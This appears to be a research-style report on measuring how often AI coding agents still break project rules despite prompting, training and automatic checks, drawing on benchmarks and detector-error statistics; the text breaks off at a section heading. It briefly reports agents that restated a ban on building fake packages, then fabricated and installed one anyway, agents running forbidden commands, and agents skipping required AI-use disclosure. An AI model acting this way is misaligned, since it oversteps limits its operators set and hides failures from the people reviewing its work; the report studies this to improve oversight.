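# Measuring the rule violations that remain in AI coding assistants after prompting and training

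## What is a residual violation rate?

The residual violation rate is the share of occasions on which a language model writing code still breaks a rule that applied, with a stated set of measures in place to prevent it. Software teams set these rules, such as which tools to run or how to name a test. The measures include writing the rules into the prompt, adding worked examples, training the model further and checking its work automatically.

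A residual violation rate measures how often an AI coding assistant still breaks a rule after prompting and training. For example, a team might give its agent the rule "never use npm in this repository" because the project uses pnpm. Both programs install JavaScript packages, and each keeps a lockfile, a record of the exact versions it installed. *Solving the Issue of Claude Code Running npm install in pnpm Projects*, a developer's post, explains that Anthropic's coding agent tends to run `npm install` whatever the project uses, which creates a second lockfile and a conflict in a pnpm project. Even if the agent receives the rule at the start of every session, it might still run `npm install` when it finds a package missing while fixing a bug. Pocock, in *How To Use Claude Code Hooks To Enforce The Right CLI*, says that a written instruction to use pnpm works "most of the time".

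An agent sometimes breaks a rule because it has lost sight of it. Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, separates this kind of failure, called omission, in which the model does not attend to the rule while it generates, from override, in which it puts common code patterns or finishing the task ahead of the rule. Two logged runs in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) look much more like override. The agents had to get a repository running, and their system prompt forbade them to build stand-ins for missing packages. In both runs the agent restated the rule as it worked, and in one it also wrote that it ought to report that the environment could not be configured. Both times it then wrote a fake package and installed it.

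### Agents, harnesses and rule files

A coding agent is a language model that reads a repository, edits files and runs commands through a harness, which is the software that supplies the model's prompts and tools and executes its commands. "Coding assistant" is a broader term that also covers models that only return code. An agent's model only produces text. To run `npm install`, for example, the model writes a request, and the harness runs the command and adds the result to the text the model reads next.

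A residual violation rate describes a particular model in a particular harness, and either can be changed separately. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) compared four agents, two of which used OpenAI's Codex harness and differed only in the model. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) kept the model fixed, running Claude Opus 5 in versions of Claude Code that lacked the file-editing tools, lacked the shell, or were a year old. The agent solved between 34 and 37 of 45 tasks in every setting. That result concerns working code, and rule-following may depend more on the harness, because the harness determines which text reaches the model and which commands are run.

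Teams keep most of their standing rules in a project rule file, a text file in the repository with a name like AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, call these agent context files and note that the main tools load them automatically when a session begins. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes their contents as "context, not enforced configuration", meaning that the model reads the rules but nothing in the file forces it to follow them. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) points out that the file also has no built-in way to confirm that the agent followed any of the rules, so without other tooling a missed rule may go unnoticed.

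### Four layers

A layer is one measure meant to make rules hold. Written rules are the most common, and the project file is only one place to put them. Huang, Que and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-IF*, list six places from which instructions reach a coding agent:

- the harness's own default text
- the system prompt, which a developer writes to set the agent's role and general behaviour
- descriptions of tools
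- descriptions of reusable skills
- the project file
- the user's request

Written rules are cheap, and a team can change them between one session and the next. They leave the model as it was.

The prompt can also include few-shot examples, which are sample tasks with answers that follow the rules. For the npm rule, an example might show a task that needs a new package and an answer that runs `pnpm add`. Language models tend to continue patterns in their context, and an example can clarify what a short rule leaves ambiguous. But examples take up space in the prompt, and each covers only the kind of case that someone thought to include.

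Preference training changes the model itself. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same task, one that follows the rule and one that breaks it. Training then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. The resulting tendency can persist when the prompt does not mention the rule, at least on tasks that resemble the training ones. Vendors have normally done general preference training on a commercial model before a team gets access to it. As a layer, preference training therefore means further training aimed at the rules in question, and a model with "no layer" has still been trained.

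Automatic checks inspect output or commands during the work, and block them or request a repair. The check may be a program or a model with a fixed rubric. Sharma's ContextCov, for example, compiles rule files into checks. To check npm commands, it places a small wrapper script named `npm` in a directory that the shell searches before it reaches the real program. When the agent calls npm, the wrapper runs first and tests the command against the stored rules. If the command breaks a rule, the wrapper prints the rule and exits with an error, so the real npm never starts, and the agent can read the message and try something else. The instruction file of Microsoft's editor VS Code forbids `npm run compile`, and this wrapper can catch that command every time the command reaches it. The same file forbids one component to use another's storage keys, which can't be enforced by matching commands against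 a list. For such rules, ContextCov uses a language model to judge the change and issues only a warning.

### The rate itself

The definition needs a few terms to be narrow. A rule is one explicit requirement on the code or on the way of working, specific enough for someone to judge it kept or broken. "Use pnpm" qualifies and "write clean code" does not; Sharma likewise sets aside instructions too vague to put into practice before asking whether an agent complied. A chance is one occasion on which a rule applied, so that the agent could keep it or break it. An agent that fixes a typo in a comment may have no chance to break the npm rule, and an agent that adds three packages one at a time may have three (where exactly to draw the line around a chance is a choice, and it moves the result). A violation is a chance on which the agent broke the rule. Then, for a stated set of layers:

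residual violation rate = violations with those layers in place ÷ chances with those layers in place

Suppose a team runs the same tasks four times, adding a layer each time, and the assistant has 1,000 chances to break a rule in each run.

| Layers in place (invented figures) | Violations in 1,000 chances | Residual violation rate | Share of the original 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 40% | 100% |
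| System prompt | 150 | 15% | 37.5% |
| System prompt and examples | 120 | 12% | 30% |
| System prompt, examples and preference training | 30 | 3% | 7.5% |

The 40% in the top row is the baseline rate, how often the model violates the rule on the same tasks when nobody tells it the rule. The model therefore follows the rule 60% of the time without being told.

People might call either of two figures in the bottom row "residual". With every layer in place, the agent still breaks the rule in 3% of the cases where it could, which is how often a team about to use it can expect trouble. The other figure, 7.5%, is the share of the original number of violations that remains.

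The residual rate and the surviving share can change independently. Suppose a model that hasn't been told a rule breaks it on only 40 chances in 1,000, and still breaks it on 30 with every layer in place. The residual rate is again 3%, but 75% of the original violations remain, so the layers have achieved little. If another rule starts with 800 violations per 1,000 chances and ends with 60, the surviving share is 7.5%, as in the table, but the team has twice as many violations to clean up.

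*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 29 checks taken from one user's past corrections of a coding agent. The models satisfied 31.6% of the applicable checks with no rules in the prompt, 55.0% with all the rules written out, and 70.1% with the relevant rules plus a checker that tested the agent's behaviour against explicit criteria. The corresponding violation rates are 68.4%, 45.0% and 29.9%. Nobody retrained the models, so these numbers don't measure the effect of preference training. The residual rate for rules and checks together can be reported as 29.9% of applicable checks or as about 44% of the baseline rate. Both are correct, but a reader who mistakes one for the other will badly misjudge how many violations remain.

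In this report, "residual violation rate" always means violations divided by chances to break a rule, which is 3% in the invented example. The 7.5% is the surviving share. The rate seems the better measure because it needs no baseline. The surviving share changes whenever the baseline does, and a new model may well break a different set of rules by habit.

### What "after" means

Violations that remain "after" a layer, such as training or prompting, are those that occur with that layer in place. Preference training comes first, possibly months before anyone sets the task. The trained model then reads the system prompt, the rule file and the examples, and these shape its output jointly with the training, rather than each layer filtering out violations that the previous one missed. Only an automatic check resembles a filter, since it acts on something the model has already proposed, and even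 then the error message goes back into the context and affects what the model does next.

The invented figures illustrate the problem with treating the layers as filters. The system prompt appears to let through 37.5% of violations, the examples 80% of those, and preference training 25% of those, which multiplies to 7.5%. Any set of figures would multiply out this way, so the result is not evidence that the layers act as filters. The 25% describes only what preference training did for a model that also had this prompt and these examples. With an empty prompt, the same training might have cut the 400 violations to 60, or only to 300, and we can't tell which from the table. Separating the layers' effects requires comparisons designed for that purpose.

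The last 30 violations need not be among the earlier 120, because a retrained model writes new answers to every task. It might keep the rule on 100 of the 120 chances where it used to fail and break it on 10 where it used to succeed, which would make 20 old violations and 10 new ones. Even "surviving share" is therefore a little loose, since it compares two totals and doesn't show which individual violations persisted.

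### What studies report instead

"Residual violation rate" is not a standard metric name. *SARC* (2026), a framework for building governance into AI agents, uses "residual violations" for those that get past imperfect enforcement, but it counts them per episode of activity and doesn't divide by the number of opportunities to break a rule. Sharma uses the same phrase in passing for the violations left in ContextCov's final output. Readers therefore have to derive residual rates from other measures in the literature, some of which convert more easily than others.

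Compliance rates are the easiest to convert into residual violation rates. In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026) turned the contributor documentation of 12 open-source projects into 823 small programs, each of which checks whether a policy was kept, broken or not applicable. The compliance rate leaves out policies that a task never triggered, so subtracting it from 100% gives the share of applicable policies that agents violated. The paper's main result is that this share was 43.1%. The agents had only the address of the policy documents and an instruction to look at them before starting.

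Huang and colleagues report rule-level accuracy, which also excludes rules that did not apply. Their 12 models scored between 72.1% and 85.9%, equivalent to violation rates of roughly 14% to 28%. They warn that an agent that obeys a rule might have done the same thing without it. All 12 models did worse on rules that conflicted with their default behavior.

Outside its 29-check diagnostic, *TellOnce* reports a "preference violation rate", which is the percentage of conversation rounds or questions with at least one confirmed violation. The name is much closer to "residual violation rate", but the measure is easy to misread. Three violations in one round count once, and rounds to which no preference applied stay in the denominator, which lowers the rate. Simple subtraction can't convert this rate into violations per opportunity.

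Clean patches raise a similar difficulty. Sharma calls a patch (the set of code changes that an agent submits) "final clean" if it has no actionable violations at the end, and ContextCov produced 265 clean patches on 300 tasks, or 88.3%. This is a clean-task rate, the share of tasks finished with no violations. The other 35 patches (11.7%) each had at least one, but a patch with one violation in fifty chances counts the same as a patch with ten violations, so the residual rate could be well below 11.7%.

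Voria and colleagues checked 6,541 commits that agents had made in real projects against the individual instructions in the rule files in force. They found that agents consistently followed some instructions and never followed others. An average hides this pattern. A residual rate of 3% might mean that an agent breaks each rule occasionally, or that it follows nearly all of them perfectly but breaks one, such as a ban on running `npm install`, every time.

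## What should be counted as a violation, and out of how many chances?

If an evaluator marks a rule as kept on a task where it didn't apply, the agent gets undeserved credit and its violation rate falls. The evaluator should therefore mark each rule as kept, broken or not applicable on each task, and include only the kept and broken verdicts in the denominator.

The choice of which rules to count as chances can change the violation rate several times over. In SWE-CC, the benchmark that Dang and colleagues built from project documentation, the average task's repository has about 89 rules. In one of the benchmark's two harnesses, agents broke about 8 of them per run when told only where to find the rules. Dividing by all 89 gives a violation rate of about 9%. Dividing by only the roughly 18 rules that applied and that the checking programs could decide gives 44%.

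### Deciding when a rule applies

Each checking program in SWE-CC has two parts. A precondition finds everything the rule applies to, such as every commit the agent made or every file it changed, and a post-condition checks whether each one follows the rule. If the precondition finds nothing, the verdict is "not applicable" and the rule is not counted in the rate. Otherwise, the program combines these results into one verdict per rule per run, so a chance in SWE-CC is one rule in one run, however many commits the agent made.

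The precondition has to describe the situation in which the rule applies. For a ban on force-pushing (overwriting a shared history with one's own), Dang and colleagues tell the checkers' author to select every push and then look for the force option. A checker that selected only forced pushes could never record a push that kept the rule, so its violation rate would be 100% whenever it selected anything. Nine of the 823 checkers have this flaw. For example, contributors to SymPy, a mathematics library, are supposed to run tests through its own wrapper, but the checker selects only direct calls to the test program pytest, so an agent that uses the wrapper gets no credit for it. Nine checkers have little effect on an average over 823, but a team with a dozen rules should watch for the problem.

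Some rules are impossible for an agent to follow. Eighteen of the checkers cover rules about a human contributor, one of which requires a person to certify that they have read and understood the change. Dang and colleagues score these rules like the rest, because the projects publish them for all contributors, but flag them so that others can leave them out. An agent working alone can't truthfully make that certification, so under the definition used here, the rule adds nothing to the agent's count of chances.

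Contradictory rules raise the same difficulty, since the agent must break one of them. *OctoBench* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of instruction-following in coding agents, excludes contradictions from its main tasks. It uses a separate set of 32 tasks, each with one contradictory pair of instructions, to record which instruction the agent follows. When the system prompt contradicted the project's documentation, the eight models followed the system prompt in 61% to 94% of cases. These results show which source a model favours, and adding such cases to a violation rate would make the rate harder to interpret.

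An evaluator also has to separate the agent's work from what was already there. An agent that changes one line in a badly formatted file hasn't broken the formatting rule on the other 200 lines. SWE-CC applies formatting rules only to lines the agent touched. It is stricter about consistency. An agent that edits a function becomes responsible for that function's docstring (the description at its top).

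Even when a rule clearly applies, the evidence may not settle whether the agent kept it. One rule requires that a new test fail on the code as it stood before the fix, which nobody can tell without running the test on the old code. SWE-CC gives no verdict in such cases, about 17% of the rules that applied, and leaves them out of the compliance rate. Excluding them explains most of the gap between two figures in the paper, the 43.1% violation rate and a statement that agents broke 7.7 of 22.6 applicable policies per run, or 34.1%. The 22.6 includes undecided rules and covers only runs whose code worked. For agents in the mini-SWE-agent harness that had only the address, the violation rate would be about 37% if they had kept every undecided rule and about 54% if they had broken every one. Readers can't work out this range for a study that doesn't publish its undecided cases.

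### What SWE-CC found

Dang and colleagues began with 1,759 rules from the 12 projects' documentation. They removed rules that left no evidence in a run, were matters of opinion or duplicated another rule, which reduced the total to 989. They then removed recommendations, leaving 823 requirements. Claude Opus 5 did most of the extraction and wrote the checkers, and human reviewers audited a sample.

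The 500 tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from Python projects with tests that check whether a fix works. Dang and colleagues also required the agent to make a commit and write a pull-request description, the text that accompanies a proposed change. They ran four models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5) in two harnesses, mini-SWE-agent and OpenHands. Each combination did every task twice, once with only the web address of the project's guidelines and once with the extracted rules in a local file, for a total of 8,000 runs. Both times, the prompt included an instruction to read the rules before starting.

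The paper reports three measures. The triggering rate is the share of a repository's rules that applied, the compliance rate is the share of those rules that the agent followed, excluding undecided cases, and the resolve rate is the share of tasks whose code passed the functional tests. The table gives averages over the four models, with an added violation rate equal to 100% minus the compliance rate.

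| Harness | Rules supplied as | Triggering rate | Compliance rate | Violation rate | Resolve rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | Web address | 24.4% | 55.7% | 44.3% | 81.7% |
| mini-SWE-agent | Local file | 25.6% | 64.4% | 35.6% | 81.4% |
| OpenHands | Web address | 24.9% | 58.2% | 41.8% | 83.9% |
| OpenHands | Local file | 26.6% | 67.0% | 33.0% | 83.1% |

The local file lowered the violation rate by almost 9 percentage points in both harnesses, and resolve rates hardly changed. So the rules didn't interfere with fixing bugs, and a team that looked only at its test results couldn't have distinguished an agent that breaks 44% of applicable rules from one that breaks 36%.

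Models varied widely around the average. In mini-SWE-agent, GPT-5.6 Luna's compliance rose by 15.8 points and Kimi K2.5's by 1.0. Kimi opened the file in only 42.6% of those runs, which probably explains some of the difference. When agents were given the web address, they tried to fetch the guidelines in 28.9% of runs and retrieved at least some of the text in 12.6%. The violation rates in the "web address" rows are therefore close to a baseline for agents that haven't seen the rules, though not a clean one, because some agents had.

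The triggering rate is included because an agent can improve its compliance by doing less. In an example from Dang and colleagues, a one-line commit with no pull-request text triggers 6 rules and follows all 6, while a fuller submission with a description and a release note triggers 24 and follows 23. The minimal submission scores 100% against 96%, though most maintainers would presumably prefer the fuller one.

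A layer can also change the number of chances. With the local file, agents in OpenHands triggered 23.5 rules per run, up from 22.0, partly because they wrote more of the pull-request material that the rules govern. The violation rates before and after are therefore measured over slightly different sets of chances. The effect is small here, but it could be larger for a rule such as "add a changelog entry in this format", because an agent that hasn't read the rule may never write an entry.

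Of the 823 rules, 304 never applied in any run. Many of these describe procedures that a bug fix doesn't involve, such as retiring an old function over several releases. The benchmark gives no evidence on whether agents would follow the 304 rules.

The rates differ greatly by kind of rule. These are the OpenHands figures, converted from compliance to violations:

| Kind of rule | Rules | Triggering rate, web address | Violation rate, web address | Violation rate, local file |
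|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted contributions | 37 | 93.2% | 79.4% | 69.3% |
| Pull-request and release details | 57 | 37.5% | 60.4% | 41.1% |
| Code and quality | 35 | 82.5% | 58.5% | 45.6% |
| Documentation and docstrings | 224 | 6.0% | 37.8% | 37.4% |
| Git and commit conventions | 40 | 55.7% | 36.6% | 9.9% |
| Tests and test style | 160 | 26.4% | 29.0% | 25.4% |
| Specialised changes | 107 | 1.2% | 27.2% | 30.7% |
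| Language and framework style | 163 | 25.4% | 15.8% | 14.1% |

Compliance with commit conventions improved most when agents could read them. Many of these conventions are arbitrary. For example, Django's commit subjects should be in the past tense and end with a full stop, while most projects ask for the opposite, and an agent couldn't guess that. Compliance with language style rules was already high and barely changed, probably because models write conventional Python anyway. The figure for code and quality is less reliable than it looks because the checkers could decide only 27% of the cases where those rules applied.

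Rules on AI-assisted contributions, most of which require some disclosure, make up only 4% of the rules, but they apply in almost every run and agents usually break them. They account for about 40% of all violations when agents had only the address, based on multiplying each category's violation rate by its number of verdicts. Without them, the overall violation rate would be about 33% instead of 43%. The 43% figure therefore depends partly on which rules a bug fix triggers, and a team whose rules are mostly about code style should expect a much lower rate.

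### The final code and the work behind it

A rule can govern what the agent submits or how it works. An evaluator can check "Keep commit summaries under 72 characters" by reading the finished commit. Checking "Run the test suite before committing" requires the trajectory, the record of the agent's steps, because two agents may submit identical patches when only one of them ran the tests. Dang and colleagues found that, among runs whose code passed the functional tests, 50.3% of violations were in the trajectory. Checking only the final patch would have missed them.

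The share of violations that a careful human reviewer couldn't detect is likely smaller than 50.3%. The paper classifies rules about disclosing AI use under trajectory, since a checker has to know how the agent produced the work. But anyone reading a pull request can see that it contains no disclosure, and missing disclosures probably make up a good part of the 50.3%, given how many of the violations come from AI-contribution rules.

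Violations that the agent later repairs are harder to classify. Suppose an agent runs `npm install` in a pnpm project, notices the second lockfile, deletes it and finishes with pnpm. The patch is fine, but the agent did run the forbidden command. For a formatting rule, only the final state matters, and counting every untidy draft would penalise ordinary work. If the rule forbids deleting data or contacting an outside server, a later repair may not undo the harm, so the action itself should count. Sharma's "final clean" measure for ContextCov uses the final state. Whoever writes a rule needs to decide before grading starts whether it covers the agent's actions or only the final state, because otherwise graders will decide case by case.

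### Rates per chance and rates per task

Suppose an agent does 100 tasks, each with 20 chances to break a rule, and commits 100 violations. The violation rate is 100 ÷ 2,000, or 5% per chance. The share of tasks that contain a violation could still be anywhere from 5%, if the agent broke a rule at every chance in five tasks and at none in the others, to 100%, if it committed one violation in every task.

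If violations were independent, meaning that one violation made another in the same task neither more nor less likely, the probability of a clean task would be 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 36%. The other 64% would contain at least one violation:

share of tasks with a violation = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

where p is the violation rate per chance and n the number of chances in a task. On the same assumption, a team that wants 90% of its tasks clean needs a rate of about 0.5% per chance. A rate that sounds low can still mean that somebody has to correct most of the agent's work.

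OctoBench shows how much the pass rate per check can differ from the pass rate per task. It has 217 tasks in three harnesses (Claude Code, Kilo and Droid) and 7,098 yes-or-no checks, about 33 per task. Ding and colleagues ran each of eight models available at the end of 2025 three times per task, and averaged the verdicts of three language models that judged whether the agent kept each rule. They excluded conditional checks whose conditions never arose. The models passed 79.8% to 85.6% of checks, but passed every check in only 9.7% to 28.1% of tasks.

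The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, passed 85.6% of checks. If its failures were independent, fewer than 1% of tasks would be clean with all 33 checks applied, and fewer than 5% with 20 checks per task. In fact, 28.1% of tasks were clean, which means the failures cluster in some tasks. The formula above would have greatly understated the model's clean-task rate, so clean-task rates have to be measured directly.

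The two measures can rank the same systems differently. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 89.3% of checks in Kilo and 84.4% in Claude Code, but it finished 20.0% of tasks clean in Kilo and 28.4% in Claude Code. The harnesses had different checks and tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the harness. The clean-task rate also falls as the checklist gets longer, so it is hard to compare across studies. The rate per chance seems better for comparing layers, and the clean-task rate for estimating how often a person will have to step in.

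The violation rate also depends on how results are averaged. For OctoBench, Ding and colleagues compute the share of checks passed within each task and then average over tasks, so every task has equal weight. Suppose one task has 2 chances and 1 violation, and another has 98 chances and 1 violation. Averaging the two tasks' violation rates gives about 25.5%, while dividing all violations by all chances, which is how the residual violation rate is defined here, gives 2%. Subtracting OctoBench's figures from 100% approximates the residual violation rate only if tasks have similar numbers of applicable checks, or if the rate doesn't vary with that number.

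The way rules are written also affects the count. Django requires commit subjects to use the past tense and end with a full stop. SWE-CC treats this as one rule, so a subject that breaks both parts counts as one violation. If the rule were split in two, the same subject would count as two violations out of two chances. How rules are split matters less than keeping the split the same when comparing layers.

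### Severity

A violation rate per chance gives a misnamed test the same weight as a deleted database. Models that make errors equally often can still differ in how severe those errors are. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) scored the answers of 21 openly available models to 10,000 questions on a severity scale from 0 to 4. Error rates left 64.5% of the variation in severity profiles between models unexplained. The questions weren't about code, but there is no obvious reason why rule violations by coding agents would be more uniform in severity.

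One response is to weight each violation, say 10 points for a serious one and 1 for a minor one, and add them up. This can help a team that must choose between two versions of an agent and knows roughly how much work each kind of violation takes to repair. But the total is a poor replacement for the counts, because it depends heavily on the weights. Suppose that over 1,000 chances agent A commits 30 minor violations and agent B commits 3 serious ones. Both score 30. Changing the weight for serious violations to 5 would halve agent B's score, and changing it to 20 would double it, though neither agent's behavior has changed. A reader who sees only the total also can't recover the counts or apply different weights.

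Weighting test items may also change the error rate less than people expect. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested question-answering about building rules and gave its 150 test items weights of 3, 2 or 1, totalling 386, with life-safety items weighted highest. So many items had high weights that even if every error had fallen on a life-safety item, the weighted error rate would have been only about 17% higher than the plain one (3 × 150 ÷ 386 ≈ 1.17). The actual difference was about 4%. When a weighted score hardly differs from the plain rate, the reason may be the choice of weights more than the pattern of errors.

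It is better to publish severity alongside the counts. *GroundEval* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, multiplies an agent's score by (1 − v)², where v is its violation rate, so an agent with a 50% rate keeps a quarter of its score. It also reports the unadjusted score and separate rates for three kinds of violation, so readers who disagree with the penalty can undo it. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) uses a threshold instead. Judges score each run from 0 to 5 for severity, and the main result is the share of runs scoring 3 or more, with the average score reported second. For a coding team, the simplest version is a separate violation rate for each severity class, with its own numerator and denominator. For a rule that nobody may ever break, the number of violations matters more than any average that includes them.

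### Intentions that nobody stated

Code can follow every stated rule and still not do what the developer wanted. Haing, Vidra and Setty (2026) measured this in *DevIntent* with 49 short Python problems. They removed some requirements from each problem's full description, then gave the model the reduced description and one visible test that it could satisfy. Hidden tests then checked the removed requirements. Among solutions that pass the visible test, their violation rate is the share that fail at least one hidden test, averaged over problems.

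With five solutions per problem, the violation rate was 54.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 63.5% for GPT-4.1. These rates cover 47 and 46 problems, respectively, because no solution to the others passed the visible test. The 95% confidence intervals are wide and overlap (40.4% to 68.1% and 50.0% to 76.5%), so the study doesn't show that one model is better. On over 90% of problems, either all of a model's passing solutions violated the hidden intent or none did.

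These failures shouldn't count toward a residual violation rate, because the models couldn't have followed an instruction they never received. One prompt asked for the unique elements of a list, and every solution failed a hidden requirement to sort them. Another asked for a function that swaps upper and lower case, with a hidden requirement to reverse any string that contains no letters. All five solutions that the paper reports for this problem failed, and it is hard to see how any programmer could have guessed the requirement. A third problem, on prime factors, also had a hidden requirement of ascending order, but every solution passed because the usual method produces factors in that order. The models did whatever was usual, which sometimes matched what Haing and colleagues had in mind. One person decided what the intent was for each problem, so the paper presents its results as a relative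 diagnostic.

The denominator is also different, because the paper counts solutions rather than individual requirements. A solution with three hidden requirements counts as one failure whether it misses one or all three. Pooling the paper's counts for individual hidden requirements gives failure rates of about 34% for Sonnet and 37% for GPT-4.1. These are well below the headline figures, just as rates per chance are below rates per task.

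DevIntent's numbers are closer to a baseline rate. A team can use failures like these to find rules it should have written. If reviewers keep sending code back because lists are unsorted, the team can add "return lists in ascending order" to the project file. After that, each function that returns a list counts as a chance to follow or break the rule. Regrading old runs against the new rule would only give its baseline rate, because the agent hadn't been told the rule during those runs.

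## How are violations detected, and how do detection errors change the rate?

If a detector wrongly flags 5% of the cases where an agent followed a rule, it will report a 5% violation rate for an agent that never breaks the rule. Such errors hardly matter when the true rate is 40%, but when several safeguards have brought it down to 1% or 2%, most of the reported violations may be false alarms.

### What each kind of detector can see

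The simplest detector is a pattern check, which searches text for a fixed form such as `npm install`. It misses `npm i`, the short form of the same command, and wrongly flags a comment warning against `npm install`. A syntax-tree check parses the code first, so it can distinguish a function call from a comment. Under Django's guidelines, tests should use `assertIs` to compare a value with true or false, and Dang and colleagues show a patch that passed every test but used `assertTrue`. A syntax-tree check can find each direct call to `assertTrue`, but it would miss one inside a helper function in a file it doesn't parse.

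A command log can be used to check rules about how the agent works, but it shows only the commands the agent typed. If the agent runs `make setup`, that can start a script that runs npm, and the log won't show the npm command. *Auditable Agents* (2026) points out that one missing field can also make a whole class of rules impossible to check from the log, however many events it holds. For instance, if the log doesn't record user approvals, nobody can tell from it whether the agent asked before using a restricted tool.

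Static analysis examines code without running it and follows values along many possible paths, so it can check a rule such as "never put raw user input into a database query" across several files. Because analysers only approximate what the program could do, they warn about paths that never occur, and tuning them to give fewer warnings makes them miss more violations. Formal verification proves that code meets a mathematical specification for every input. A proof leaves almost no room for missed violations of the specification, but someone has to write the specification, and it may not match the rule the team had in mind. A failed proof attempt doesn't show that the code breaks the specification, because the prover may be too weak to verify correct code. Neither method helps with rules about commit messages.

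Some rules can be checked only by reading what the assistant wrote, such as a rule that the pull-request description must give the reason for the change. A judge, meaning a language model that decides whether a rule was kept, can check these, but its errors are harder to predict. Jin and Chen (2025), in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, gave three older models correct solutions to programming problems and asked whether the code met the description. On one set of short Python problems, GPT-4o accepted 52.4% of the correct solutions when asked only for a yes or no. When the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix, it accepted 11.0%. The other two models' acceptance rates fell by 6 and 11 percentage points. A prompt that made GPT-4o describe the required behaviour and the actual behaviour before comparing them raised its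 acceptance rate to 85.4%. But every solution was correct, so a judge that approved everything would have scored 100%. The experiment therefore can't show whether this prompt makes a judge miss more real faults.

More recent judges have erred in the other direction on a harder task. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) showed three judges the patches from 35 coding-agent submissions for 250 SWE-bench issues but withheld the test results. For the median submission, the judges accepted 40% to 66% of the patches that had failed the tests and rejected 10% to 22% of those that had passed. In both studies, the judges assessed whether code works, and a judge may find a naming rule much easier to check. Even so, a team can't assume it knows in advance which way a judge will err.

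### Testing the detector

Developers usually start testing a checking program with made-up cases, including at least one for each verdict (kept, broken and not applicable). Dang and colleagues use exactly three cases. For TellOnce, Zhou and colleagues generate three to nine per check, and a separate reviewer sees the rule, the check and the cases but not the expected answers. If a clear rule never gets a reliable check, the agent still receives it as guidance, but the system doesn't test it, so any violation rate based on the checks excludes that rule.

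*PersonaCodeBench* (2026) used 133 made-up cases to test a program that checks the format of an agent's handoff notes. The program accepted all 30 valid notes, including some at the 180-word limit, and rejected all 93 invalid ones, including some with 181 words. It returned "unresolved" for the ten cases with missing evidence. The test shows that the program enforces the format correctly, but it can't show whether the notes are true. Because the cases weren't a random sample of real work, the perfect score also doesn't estimate the program's error rate in use.

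For that, people have to label real output, without knowing the detector's verdict or which layers were in place. They will disagree on some of it. Cohen's kappa measures how far two sets of labels agree beyond what random labelling would produce. Suppose two reviewers label the same 200 chances:

| Invented figures | B: broken | B: kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: broken | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| A: kept | 10 | 170 | 180 |
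| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

The reviewers agree on 180 of the 200, or 90%. But each of them marks 10% as broken, and two people who gave out labels at random in those proportions would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82%. Kappa is the agreement above that level, divided by the most that was possible:

κ = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than random. The low figure here reflects a real problem, because both reviewers marked only 10 of the 30 cases that at least one of them marked as a violation. If each had marked half of all cases as violations and they had still agreed on 90%, kappa would be 0.80.

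The two people who audited SWE-CC's checkers agreed on 94.0% of them, with a kappa of 0.72. In Kruthof (2026), *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, checking programs and a judge agreed on 96.3% of verdicts, but kappa was only 0.16. These two figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 95.6% agreement, because nearly every verdict was "kept". Kappa tends to be low when one label is rare, so it is best to publish it with the four counts it is calculated from.

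### Correcting the observed rate

Two numbers describe a detector's errors. Sensitivity is the share of real violations that it flags, and specificity is the share of kept rules that it correctly leaves unflagged. The observed rate combines real violations that the detector caught with kept rules that it flagged by mistake:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

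Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen's 1978 correction for medical screening tests estimates the true rate from the observed rate and the test's sensitivity and specificity. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for model judges, but counts correct answers instead of violations, so sensitivity and specificity swap places. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, an observed violation rate of 8% becomes (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or about 3.5%, which means that more than half of the reported violations were false positives.

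The same detector gives these results at different true rates:

| True rate | Violations caught | False alarms | Observed rate | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18.0% | 4.0% | 22.0% | 82% |
| 2% | 1.8% | 4.9% | 6.7% | 27% |
| 1% | 0.9% | 4.95% | 5.85% | 15% |
| 0% | 0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0% |

A layer that cuts the true violation rate from 20% to 2% removes 90% of violations, but the rate measured by the detector falls only from 22% to 6.7%, a reduction of about 70%. False alarms rise slightly as violations fall, because there are more kept rules to misjudge. An uncorrected detector of this kind therefore understates how well a good layer works, and the better the layer, the larger the distortion.

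One remedy that takes little work is for people to check every case the detector flags. In 1,000 chances to break a rule, at a true rate of 1%, they would read about 59 cases and find 9 of the 10 real violations. This works because the detector's sensitivity is high. Checking flagged cases does not find the violations the detector missed.

The correction also adds uncertainty, because sensitivity and specificity are estimates. Suppose the observed 8% comes from 1,000 chances to break the rule, and the team estimated sensitivity from 100 known violations and specificity from 100 cases where the rule was known to be kept. The variance formula that Lee and colleagues use, without their small-sample adjustments, gives a 95% confidence interval from 0% to about 8.8% around the corrected 3.5%. Uncertainty about specificity accounts for about 86% of the variance. With 1,000 kept cases, the interval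 would narrow to between 1.0% and 6.0%. Under their rule for dividing up the labelling work, a team in this position should label about eight kept cases for every violation, though most people would probably do the reverse.

### What happens when the judge changes

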